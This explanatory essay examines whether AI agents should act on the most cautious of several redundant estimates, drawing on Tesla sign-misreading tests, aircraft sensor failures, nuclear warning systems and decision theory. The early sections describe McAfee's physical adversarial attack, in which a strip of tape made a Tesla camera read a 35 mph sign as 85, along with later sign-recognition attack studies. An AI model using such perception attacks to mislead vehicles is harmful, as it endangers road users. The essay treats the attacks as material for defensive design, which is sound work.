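# Acting on the Most Cautious of Several Estimates: Redundant Signals as a Safeguard Against Perception Failures in AI Agents

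## A misread speed limit, and the terms used here

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, often without a person approving each step. Such an agent may have several ways to estimate the same thing. A car can get the speed limit from a roadside sign, from a stored map or, roughly, from how fast the other cars are going. When these estimates disagree, an agent following the *minimum rule* acts on the most cautious one, which for a speed limit is the lowest. Similar ideas appear in reliability engineering, where designers add backup parts in case one breaks, and in reinforcement learning, where a program that learns from recorded data may assume the worst about actions that the data barely cover.

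### McAfee's test

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published an example of the kind of failure that the rule should prevent. Its researchers stuck a strip of black electrical tape about two inches long on a 35 mph speed limit sign, extending the middle of the 3. A Tesla's camera read the sign as 85 mph, and the car's cruise control began accelerating towards that speed. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Steve Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, describes the work. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.

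The project took 18 months and began in a laboratory, with a webcam and a sign classifier that the team had built. The classifier still identified signs correctly when they were partly covered or had stickers in random places, in one case with about 96% confidence. Stickers in calculated positions made it read a stop sign as an "added lane" sign and a 35 as a 45. The team then tried the stickers on two Teslas whose software it could not inspect, a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had Tesla's first-generation driver-assistance hardware, which used a Mobileye camera system built on the EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost at once. The researchers then removed stickers to find the point at which the trick would fail, but it still worked when they had gone from four stickers to a single strip of tape.

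The misread limit could change the car's speed through Speed Assist, a Tesla feature that works out the current limit and displays it. A software release had let drivers set the cruise control to that limit immediately. In McAfee's demonstration, the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the system took 85 as its target, and the car sped up. This seemed to work only when the driver first engaged cruise control in that way. Povolny could not say why the order of the steps mattered because Tesla's software is closed, according to Ratchet+Wrench, a trade magazine for repair shops. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) overstates the result a little, since McAfee's driver braked well before the car reached 85.

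McAfee told Bloomberg that the tape did not pose a serious risk to motorists (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*), and Povolny thought it unlikely that anyone would try the trick on the road before cars were truly autonomous. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that it had designed the system to assist a human driver. The claim that the sign could fool a person is doubtful, because many people who saw it did not realise that anyone had altered it, which suggests that they read it as 35.

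The flaw was also in an older generation of hardware. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and could not reproduce the misreading, though it called these tests "very limited". The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not appear to read speed limit signs at all. Tesla had stated this in *How Speed Assist Works*, a page from a later Model S manual, but its 2020.36 software update soon restored sign reading, according to Electrek, a news site about electric cars.

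Tests on other production cars since then have given mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published methods for hiding signs from four car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations of method, sign and car had no effect. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, reports a 97% success rate at making cars display a false sign. Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States fit cameras that read signs, so misreadings matter beyond one manufacturer.

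A car can also get the speed limit wrong without an attacker. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road in Brussels with a 30 km/h limit, and that its top speeds on those 16 averaged 44 km/h. The car displayed a limit that was too high on roughly 90% of the tested stretches. In some cases the screen briefly showed the 30 sign and then went back to a limit of 50.

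This fault differs from McAfee's, though one car with one software version is too little evidence to tell how common it is. The 2016 camera misread the sign, and the car relied on that reading. In Brussels, the camera sometimes read the sign correctly, but the system still displayed the higher number, presumably from another source such as a stored map.

### Three signals for one speed limit

A *signal* is one source of information about a quantity that the agent needs. For a speed limit there are at least three.

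The sign is the most direct of them, and the car reads it with a camera. Tape can spoil the reading, and in the *Speed Assist* chapter of its current Model Y manual, Tesla warns of other causes: heavy rain, snow, fog, glare, a dirty windscreen and objects that conceal the sign.

A car can instead use a stored map, finding its position by satellite and looking up the road's recorded limit. Tape on a sign doesn't affect this, but the record may be out of date, or the car may look up the wrong road. Tesla gives the example of software that places a car on a nearby freeway when it is on a surface street, or the reverse. The limit is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

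The third signal is the speed of nearby cars. If everyone else is doing about 35, a limit of 85 is hard to believe. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* argues more broadly that nearly all human drivers would at least suspect a mistake if they saw a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street. Traffic is only indirect evidence about the limit, because it shows how fast people choose to drive, and it is unavailable on an empty road. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a study Tesla released in September 2026 concluded that its cars do not speed excessively and that they match the speed of surrounding traffic. That can be true of a car that breaks the limit, if the traffic around it does too.

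*Redundancy* means having more than one signal or component for the same job. The cars that McAfee tested may already have had some. Tesla's *Speed Assist* chapter in an older Model S manual, undated but written for cars with a single forward camera, describes software that compares each detected sign against GPS data to determine the limit. If that description fits the 2016 cars, they had a map available in principle and still accepted the 85. The map may have had no entry for that road, or the software may have given the sign priority; outsiders can't tell which. A second signal protects people only if the system has a rule for what to do when the two disagree. Carmakers use various rules for this. In its reply to McAfee, Mobileye promised that autonomous cars would add crowdsourced maps for "more robust redundancies".

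A single signal can also have redundancy built into it. An *ensemble* is a group of trained models whose outputs a system combines, such as three separately trained classifiers run on the same camera image. An ensemble guards against the quirks of one model, but it helps less when a sign misleads every model. One of McAfee's laboratory attacks, which caused a 35 sign to be read as a 45, also worked on three standard image-recognition networks.

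A *missed hazard* occurs when the system fails to react to a real danger, as when a car mistakes a 35 mph street for an 85 mph road. A *false alarm* occurs when the system reacts to a danger that is not there, as when a car on a freeway slows to 35 mph because its map wrongly places it on the street alongside. A *single-perception failure* is a missed hazard that does harm and comes from trusting one wrong reading that nothing else checked. McAfee's test avoided this only because the person at the wheel acted as a second check and braked.

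### The argument for the minimum rule

Suppose the Tesla had compared three numbers: 85 from the camera, 35 from the map and, say, 38 from the cars around it. The minimum rule sets the limit at

min(85, 35, 38) = 35

and the tape makes no difference. The car does not have to work out which signal is wrong, or even notice that something is wrong. In Brussels, a car that took the lower of the sign's 30 and the other source's 50 would have used 30. (It would have had to use that figure to control its speed, and not merely to fill in the display.)

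The rule can use only the estimates the agent has at that moment. On an empty road with no map entry, the camera's 85 is the only estimate, so the agent relies on that single reading, as it would without the rule.

These two cases are not enough to justify the rule in general, because the lowest number happened to be right in both. The argument rests on four premises, and later sections test each one.

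1. There is a cautious direction. An error one way does less harm than an error the other way, and the designer knows in advance which way that is. For speed limits the lower number looks like the safer mistake. For other quantities the cautious estimate may be the highest one, as with the probability that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. If neither direction is safer, "the most cautious estimate" does not pick anything out.

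2. Errors on the unsafe side cost much more. This is a claim about the size of the difference, and a slight difference will not do, because the rule accepts extra errors of the cheap kind in order to avoid some of the expensive kind. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), a paper about combining several sign classifiers, has a useful contrast. A classifier that reads a 20 sign as a 70 may send the car far above a safe speed. One that confuses a school crossing with a cycle crossing does little harm, since both signs tell the driver to watch out. The rule has a lot to offer in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

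3. The signals do not fail together. The lowest of three estimates is too high only if all three are too high. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each signal gives too high a limit on one road in a hundred, and that the errors are independent, so that an error in one signal makes an error in another no more likely. All three will then be too high on one road in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that the three always go wrong on the same roads, perhaps because the limit has just changed, the new sign is hidden behind a tree, and the map and the other drivers still go by the old limit. The rate is one in a hundred again, exactly what a single signal would have given. Real signals fall somewhere between these extremes. Errors that occur together more often than independence would predict are *correlated errors*, and how much protection the rule gives depends heavily on how correlated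 they are.

4. Overcaution is affordable. *Overcaution* is caution that costs more than the harm it prevents. The minimum rule tends to produce it, because for the lowest estimate to be too low, only one of the signals has to be too low. If each of the three independent signals gives too low a limit on one road in a hundred, the lowest of them will be too low on about three roads in a hundred (1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03). So the agent makes the cheap mistake about three times as often as it would with one signal, and someone has to bear the cost of all that needless slowing. A fourth signal of the same quality would make the dangerous error rarer still, and would raise the rate of needless slowing to about four in a hundred.

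## Which estimate is the cautious one

The argument's first premise is that a cautious direction exists. To make this exact, write L(x, q) for the harm that follows when the agent acts on an estimate x and the true value is q. Lower is the *cautious direction* if

L(q − d, q) < L(q + d, q)

for every true value q and every size of error d that the agent is likely to meet. In other words, an estimate that is too low always does less harm than one that is too high by the same amount. If the inequality runs the other way, higher is the cautious direction. If it holds for some values and fails for others, the quantity has no cautious direction overall, though it may have one within a certain range.

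### Cautious estimates and cautious actions

An estimate does no harm until the agent acts on it, so L depends on both the estimate and the action. For example, a car that takes 35 mph as the limit can slow down by easing off the accelerator or by braking hard, which is more dangerous with a lorry close behind.

A *cautious estimate* is the available estimate furthest in the cautious direction, such as the lowest of several speed limits. A *cautious action* is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call the rule that picks this action minimax, because it minimises the maximum harm. An agent can take a cautious action without a cautious estimate. For example, a car that reads a speed limit of 85 could hold its present speed until another signal confirms the limit. Safety depends on the action, and the cautious estimate is useful only as a quick way to choose it.

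A small example shows when the shortcut works. Suppose a car has two readings of the limit, 35 and 85, and either could be right. Suppose also that each mph above the true limit does 10 units of harm and each mph below it does 1 (both figures are invented). Driving at 35 does at most 50 units of harm, which happens if the limit is really 85. Driving at 85 could do 500. The cautious action turns out to be about 39.5 mph, where the worst case is roughly 45 units whichever reading is right. If speeding is k times as harmful as dawdling, the general answer is

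v = (35k + 85) / (k + 1)

which gives 35.5 mph when k is 100 and 60 mph when k is 1. So the minimum rule is a good approximation to the cautious action when errors on the unsafe side cost far more, and a poor one when the two costs are close.

### Driving slower than the traffic

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how harmful it is to drive too slowly. *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998), a review by the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a study that Solomon published in 1964, covering 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway. Crash rates were lowest for cars travelling near the average speed and rose on both sides of it, in a U-shaped curve. Cirillo found the same shape on interstate freeways in 1968, in an analysis limited to crashes between vehicles going the same way. If the curve is right, a car that obeys a false 35 mph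 limit on a freeway is in real danger.

The data behind the U were poor. The speeds of the crashed cars came from police reports, the drivers or third parties. Many of the slow cars were probably stopping, turning or joining the road, whereas the researchers had measured normal traffic well away from junctions. The Research Triangle Institute tried to fix both problems in 1970, using sensors in the surface of an Indiana highway and trained investigators at the scene of 114 crashes. Crashes involving turning vehicles made up 44% of the total. Without them, risk barely changed within 15 mph of the average speed, although vehicles going much faster or slower than average still crashed at six times the average rate.

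Later work mostly did not find the extra risk for slow drivers that makes up one side of the U. In Australia, Fildes and colleagues (1991) measured drivers' speeds without their knowledge and then asked them about past crashes. Only the faster drivers reported more crashes. Kloeden and colleagues (1997) reconstructed the speeds of more than 150 cars in injury crashes on Australian roads with a 60 km/h limit, and found the lowest risk at or below the median speed. Harkey and colleagues (1990) did find a U-shaped pattern on American urban roads, but they relied on police estimates of speed. SWOV's *How do speed differences affect road safety*, a summary from the Dutch road safety institute, concludes that recent studies which leave out manoeuvring cars find extra risk only for the faster ones. It adds that roads with larger speed differences do have more crashes, though the studies vary too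 much to quantify the link.

When the estimates differ only modestly, the lower one looks like the cautious choice. The gap between 30 and 50 km/h in Brussels is about 12 mph, within the range where the Indiana study found little change in risk. But the minimum rule can produce much bigger gaps, as when a map error leaves a car doing 35 among traffic doing 70, and there is little evidence about gaps that large. Fildes's team never saw anyone driving as slowly as the slowest drivers in Solomon's data. The sixfold figure from Indiana comes from a study of only 216 vehicles, few of which can have been at the extremes.

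There is also a theoretical reason for concern. Hauer showed in 1971 that a car is involved in the fewest overtakings, whether passing or being passed, when it travels at the median speed. The further it falls below that speed, the more often other drivers have to pass it. Very few cars drive 35 mph below the traffic, so each of them could face a high risk even though crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction accounted for only 5% of fatal crashes in the United States in 1996.

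Stopping on a motorway is the extreme case. Studies that exclude manoeuvring cars can't tell us how dangerous it is, but every driver coming up behind has to notice a stationary car in time, and a car at 70 mph carries four times the energy of one at 35. On a quiet residential street, stopping is close to harmless. So the lowest possible speed is a cautious action on one road and a reckless one on another. (Some automated cars do halt out of caution, at a cost that a later section examines.)

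### When both directions harm

Drug doses are harder still, because sometimes neither estimate is the cautious one. Warfarin slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause fatal bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, which gives a higher number when the blood clots more slowly, and they commonly aim for a result between 2 and 3. Suppose one test gives 1.6 and another gives 3.8. A doctor would raise the dose based on the first result or lower it based on the second, and either change could do serious harm if the test behind it is wrong. The sensible response is to repeat the test rather than act on either result.

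For an insulin pump, which of two blood-sugar readings is the cautious one depends on how long the pump acts on it. A pump that uses the lower reading gives less insulin, which is usually the safer mistake for an hour or two because an overdose can kill quickly. If the low reading comes from a stuck sensor and the pump keeps using it, the patient becomes dangerously ill from too little insulin.

### Waiting for two kinds of sensor

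Believing the most alarming signal can be dangerous, as false alarms in nuclear early warning show. Early on 9 November 1979, American missile crews received a false warning that a massive Soviet strike was on its way. They strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). In 1983, reflected sunlight led many people in the Soviet strategic forces to think that the United States had launched about half a dozen missiles, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008).

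The American safeguard is called "dual phenomenology". Richter and Tom explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026) that two different sources of information, in practice mainly infrared satellites and radar, must confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. This is a form of the minimum rule. If the satellites show 200 missiles and the radar shows none, the count used to decide on a counterstrike is min(200, 0) = 0. A mistaken launch requires both kinds of sensor to be wrong, and sunlight that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite does not cause one on radar.

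If a country requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a single failed sensor can hide a real one, so the country might absorb the first strike before it responds. Governments may weigh this risk differently. Richter and Tom doubt that China requires two confirmations, though they say it is hard to be confident. China has long emphasised a small nuclear force, which it might lose before it could use it, and its military prioritises reacting fast. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. Chinese researchers also want to merge data from many sensors into a single verdict. This can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, but it makes it harder for officers to check whether two separate kinds of sensor agreed.

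Which estimate is cautious can vary even within one military. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that may since have been replaced. The instruction requires unambiguous warning of an attack on North America. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, it prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports, because the missiles arrive soon after launch and the troops need time to react. Troops who take cover because of a false report lose a little time, but launching nuclear weapons because of one would be a catastrophe. Both systems estimate whether a missile is coming, but the cautious estimate differs because people respond to the warnings differently.

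### Two aircraft with false readings

The angle of attack is the angle at which air meets the wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so a high reading signals danger and the usual response is to lower the nose. Two sets of accident investigators have described what happened when a high reading was false.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically lowered the nose at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flying as Lion Air flight 610 crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the nose-down commands to the left angle-of-attack sensor, a misaligned replacement that read about 21° higher than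 the right one. The aircraft had both sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The pilots could counter each command with a switch, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released it. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force and could not hold altitude.

The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The aviation safety reference SKYbrary lists four nose-down activations in its entry *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, all triggered by an invalid reading from the left sensor.

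Boeing had relied on one sensor because it classed an unwanted MCAS activation as a "Major" hazard, which is less serious than "Hazardous". It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. Its simulator tests did not include repeated activations and moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6°, although the final design allowed 2.5° at low speeds. KNKT found that a "Hazardous" rating would generally have meant using two sensors. Boeing misjudged L by underestimating the harm an unnecessary nose-down command could do.

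Acting on the more alarming reading would have changed nothing on the Lion Air flight, because the higher of the two readings was the false one. Across the fleet, it would have made matters worse, because a fault in either sensor could then have set off MCAS on any flight. Acting on the lower reading would have prevented the nose-down commands. MCAS might then stay off when the angle really is high, but this drawback appears to be modest. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that without MCAS the control column feels lighter than the rules allow in a few conditions, such as approaching a stall, where the aircraft does not normally fly.

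Boeing's new software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time. The 21° gap on the Lion Air flight was far above that threshold. If the readings are closer, the software uses the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous output. MCAS still relies on a single sensor when the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other, but the FAA notes that a second failure could now cause only one nose-down command of at most 2.5°.

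Adding a third sensor doesn't settle which estimate is the cautious one either. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. According to the interim report of Germany's accident investigators, BFU (2015), the flight recorder showed them stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°. Those are ordinary values, but the angle at which stall protection takes over falls as the aircraft goes faster. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, that threshold had fallen to 4.2° and the computers calculated an angle 0.3° above it, so the protection lowered the nose. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain had to pull his sidestick all the way back before it levelled off about 4,000 feet lower, and nobody was hurt.

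According to the report, the flight computers used only sensors 1 and 2, which were wrong, in their calculations for as long as both appeared healthy. Sensor 3 was correct but served only as a check, so its reading had no influence on the dive. The computers rejected it about a minute after the nose-down command began because it disagreed with the other two. This sequence differs slightly from how people often describe the event, as two wrong sensors outvoting a correct one.

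Here too, the most alarming readings were the false ones, so acting on them would have led to the same dive. Acting on the lowest of the three would have avoided it. But the lowest angle-of-attack reading is not always the cautious one. A vane that freezes in cruise reads too high when the aircraft speeds up, and too low when it slows down and needs a larger angle to stay in the air. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008 after two of its vanes froze at about 32,000 feet, because water had got into the sensors during rinsing three days earlier. If an aircraft with two vanes stuck this way slowed down, both could show a safe angle as it approached a stall. The correct reading would then be the highest one, from the working third sensor.

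### Testing for a cautious direction

Before relying on the minimum rule, a designer can check that there is a known safe fallback, that harm rises steadily with the quantity, and that setting the quantity too low creates no hazard of its own.

A safe fallback is an action that is acceptable whichever estimate is right. The 737 MAX has one, because it can fly with MCAS off. It is just as important that the agent knows about the fallback. The Lufthansa aircraft could fly normally with its stall protection disabled, but the crew's handbook had no procedure for their situation. They held the nose up by hand for most of an hour, until technicians on the ground suggested switching off some of the air-data units. Airbus sent operators a procedure for this the following month.

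Lowering the quantity must also never increase the harm. Speed meets this condition with respect to the force of a crash, but steering angle does not. With a pedestrian on the left and a wall on the right, turning the wheel further to one side does not keep making the car safer, and the lowest of several proposed angles is just the one furthest to the left.

An opposite hazard is a danger that grows as the agent becomes more cautious, such as a rear-end collision on a motorway or a blood clot in a patient on too little warfarin. Often it becomes serious only beyond some point. In that case the designer can use the minimum rule within limits, for example by letting a car take the lower of two speed limits when they are 10 or 15 mph apart but requiring another response when they are 50 mph apart.

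## Taking the minimum compared with averaging, the median and voting

Instead of acting on the lowest of several speed limit estimates, an agent could average them, take the median (the middle value when sorted) or choose one by vote. The standard theory of these rules assumes that errors are random, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses which signal to corrupt.

Suppose the speed limit on a street is 35 mph. The map gives 35, traffic is moving at 40, and the camera misreads the sign. It could read 85, as in McAfee's test, or 5 if dirt covers the 3.

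| Rule | Camera reads 85 | Camera reads 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Median | 40 | 35 |
| Minimum | 35 | 5 |

The mean is inaccurate in both cases. Every extra 3 mph of error in one signal moves it by 1 mph, so a large enough error can move it any distance. The median stays close to the truth in both cases because it doesn't depend on how far off the outlying reading is. The minimum is exactly right in the first case, but in the second it makes a car drive at 5 mph in 40 mph traffic.

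If a system sorts n estimates and uses the kth lowest, the result is too high only if at least n − k + 1 of the estimates are too high, and too low only if at least k are too low. With three signals, the median (k = 2) therefore tolerates one error in either direction, while the minimum (k = 1) tolerates two high errors but no low ones. Adding more signals doesn't help the minimum with low errors, because a single low estimate is still enough to make the result too low.

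Blending the rules reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes a family of averages that weight values by their rank. The mean gives every rank the same weight, and the minimum puts all the weight on the lowest. One intermediate setting gives about 8% to the highest of three values, 24% to the middle one and 68% to the lowest. For the street above, these weights give about 40 mph when the camera reads 85 and about 15 mph when it reads 5.

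### The best choice when one error costs more

None of this takes into account how bad each error is. Let a be the loss for each mph above the true limit, and b the loss for each mph below it. Let F(x) be the probability, given everything the agent knows, that the true limit is x or lower.

Now consider raising the chosen speed a little above x. If the true limit is x or lower, the step adds a per mph to the cost. If the true limit is higher, the step saves b per mph. Going faster is therefore worthwhile as long as

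a F(x) < b (1 − F(x))

and the best speed is the one at which the two sides balance:

F(x) = b / (a + b)

The agent should therefore choose the b/(a + b) *quantile* of its belief about the limit, which is the speed that it thinks has a b/(a + b) chance of being above the true limit. If the two errors are equally bad, this is the median. If a = 9b, it is the 10% quantile, and if a = 99b, it is the 1% quantile.

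Speed limits come in steps, so the agent takes the lowest limit at which the running total of probability reaches the target. Say a car gives a 5% chance to a limit of 30, 70% to 35, 15% to 40 and 10% to 45. With a = 9b the target is 10%, which the running total first reaches at 35, so the car should drive at 35. Its expected loss there is 4b, against 6.5b at 30 and 36.5b at 40. With a = 99b the target is 1%, so the car should drive at 30, even though the limit is probably higher.

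*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces this result back to at least 1961. Economists use it to decide how many newspapers a seller should stock when unsold copies are worthless. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies it to people choosing how much protection to buy, such as electricity grid operators setting their reserves.

More generally, Gneiting argues that nobody can choose the best single-number forecast without first stating how errors will be penalized. He simulated three forecasters predicting a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One knew how the price was generated and always gave its true average, one always answered 5, and one always answered 0.05. The informed forecaster clearly had the lowest squared error. But the one who always answered 0.05 had a very slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the one who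 always answered 5 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. A rule that always gives a low answer can therefore score well or badly depending on the error measure.

The formula also holds only if harm grows in proportion to the error. If harm grows with the square of the error, which may be closer to the truth for crashes, then the size of the possible errors matters as well as their probability. Gneiting shows that the best choice is then an expectile instead of a quantile. When a limit is equally likely to be 35 or 85 and speeding is ten times as harmful as driving too slowly, the quantile is 35 and the expectile is about 39.5.

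The minimum rule doesn't use the probability of each error or how much harm it would do. This makes the rule easy to run, but it can only approximate the best choice, and is sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough.

The minimum can be far too low because it ignores how reliable each signal is. Suppose a map indicates 35 mph and slow traffic suggests 25 mph, with normally distributed errors that have standard deviations of 2 and 10 mph respectively. An average weighted by the inverse of each signal's error variance is 34.6 mph, and the 10% quantile of the combined estimate is about 32 mph. The minimum is 25 mph, set entirely by the less reliable signal.

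The minimum can also be too high, because it leaves no margin when the signals agree. If three sensors all measure the car ahead at 20 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the minimum is 20 metres, while the 10% quantile of their combined estimate is about 18.5 metres.

### Why more signals make the minimum more timid

Even when every signal is right on average, the lowest of them is not. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, a paper on combining classifiers, gives the general formula: if each estimate has probability G(y) of being y or lower, the lowest has probability

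1 − (1 − G(y))ⁿ

When G(y) is one half, the minimum falls below the truth 75% of the time with two signals, 87.5% with three and 99.9% with ten.

How far below depends on the spread of the errors. The table's second column shows the average shortfall for normal errors, in standard deviations of a single signal. The third column shows how far below the mean of the signals the agent should go if a = 9b and it has no other information about the limit.

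| Number of signals | Average shortfall of the minimum | Best margin when a = 9b | Cost ratio a/b that would justify the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 13 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.57 | about 210 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.41 | about 1.8 million |

The two middle columns show that as signals are added, the margin an agent needs shrinks, because more signals give a more precise estimate of the limit, while the margin under the minimum rule grows. With three signals, the minimum happens to be close to the right choice if speeding is nine times as harmful as driving too slowly. With ten, the margin would be right only if speeding were nearly two million times as harmful, a ratio nobody chose.

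The drift is modest. If each signal has a standard deviation of 4 mph, the minimum is about 3.4 mph too low on average with three signals and about 6.2 mph too low with ten. *Voronoi-Elitism Genetic Algorithm* (2026), a paper on optimisation, derives that for large n the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n, so going from ten signals to a hundred adds only about one more standard deviation. This approximation is poor for small n, giving 2.1 standard deviations for ten signals instead of 1.54. Correlated errors reduce the shortfall, and *Analysis and Optimal Targets Setup of a Multihead Weighing Machine* (2015), a paper on packaging machinery, gives exact formulas for that case.

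A designer who knows the number of signals and their spread could add the average shortfall back to the minimum. The same information is enough to calculate the quantile directly, so there is little reason to start from the minimum. Taking the minimum makes most sense with two or three signals whose reliability nobody has measured.

### Voting on whether to react

Many perception questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the road. Several detectors can vote on the answer, and each voting rule matches a rule for combining numerical estimates. Suppose a car has three estimates of the distance to an obstacle and brakes when the combined estimate is under 20 metres. If it takes the minimum, it brakes when at least one estimate is under 20 metres. If it takes the median, it brakes when at least two are, which is a majority vote.

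Let each of three independent detectors miss 5% of real hazards and raise a false alarm in 5% of safe situations. If any one of them can trigger the brakes, the arithmetic is the same as for the lowest of three speed limits. The miss rate is

0.05³ = 0.0125%

and the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

With two-of-three voting, the car goes wrong when exactly two detectors err or all three do:

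3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

This figure is the same for misses and for false alarms.

Real hazards are rare, which strongly affects the choice of method. The last two columns below assume that 1,000 out of a million checks involve a real hazard.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 5% | 50 | about 50,000 |
| Any of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% | about 0.1 | about 142,000 |
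| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% | about 7 | about 7,200 |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.0125% | about 143 | about 125 |

Two-of-three voting misses fewer hazards and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector. Switching from two-of-three to any-of-three prevents about seven more missed hazards but adds about 135,000 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is more than about 19,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true if a missed hazard means hitting a pedestrian and a false alarm means a touch on the brakes, but it is less plausible if each false alarm causes an emergency stop in traffic. If half the checks involved real hazards, a ratio of 19 would be enough.

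Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants and refineries routinely face this choice. They call a missed hazard a "failure on demand" and a false alarm that shuts down the plant a "spurious trip". Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, treat these as the two main types of failure. Designs have names like 1oo3, short for "one out of three", in which any one of the three sensors can force a shutdown.

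A 1oo3 design increases spurious trips, nearly tripling their rate in the example above. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, even a one-out-of-two design raises the rate. The trade magazine PTQ (2024) understates this drawback when it describes 1oo3 as greatly reducing failures on demand while doing little to improve spurious trips. PTQ recommends two-out-of-three for dealing with both problems, and *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) describes it as a commonly used arrangement in the process industry.

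The industry does not always give false alarms the attention that this arithmetic suggests they need. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate for each safety function. But Ye (2020) finds in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that safety engineers are often preoccupied with failures on demand and unfamiliar with the concept of a spurious trip rate.

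### When nobody knows the probabilities

The quantile rule requires a belief about the true limit, and the voting comparison requires error rates. An agent may have neither, for instance because its designers never measured how often the map is wrong on roads like this one. The best theoretical defence of acting on the worst case assumes this kind of ignorance.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 that a decision-maker without usable probabilities should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is called *maximin* (maximise the minimum) when outcomes are measured as benefits and minimax when they are measured as losses. The minimax form gave the cautious speed of 39.5 mph.

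Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the idea a firmer basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published as a journal article in 1989. They began with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. People offered $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability explains this, because preferring the known urn when betting on black implies that black is less likely than 50% in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on red implies the same of red, yet the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

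Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by supposing that people hold a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst one in the set. If black could be anywhere from 40% to 60% of the unknown urn, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, against $50 for the known urn. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must behave as if choosing this way. The distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either, because each can offset the other's losses.

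Their rule connects Wald's with the quantile. In the car example, the readings are 35 and 85, one of them is right, and speeding is ten times as harmful per mph as driving too slowly. If the probability that 35 is right has a single value, p, the car should drive at 35 when p is above 1/11, about 9%, and at 85 when it is below. If there is a set of possible values for p, the same two answers hold as long as the whole set lies on one side of 1/11. The car chooses 39.5 only if the set has values on both sides. So an agent that is unsure of the exact odds, but sure that 35 has at least a 20% chance of being right, should take the lower reading.

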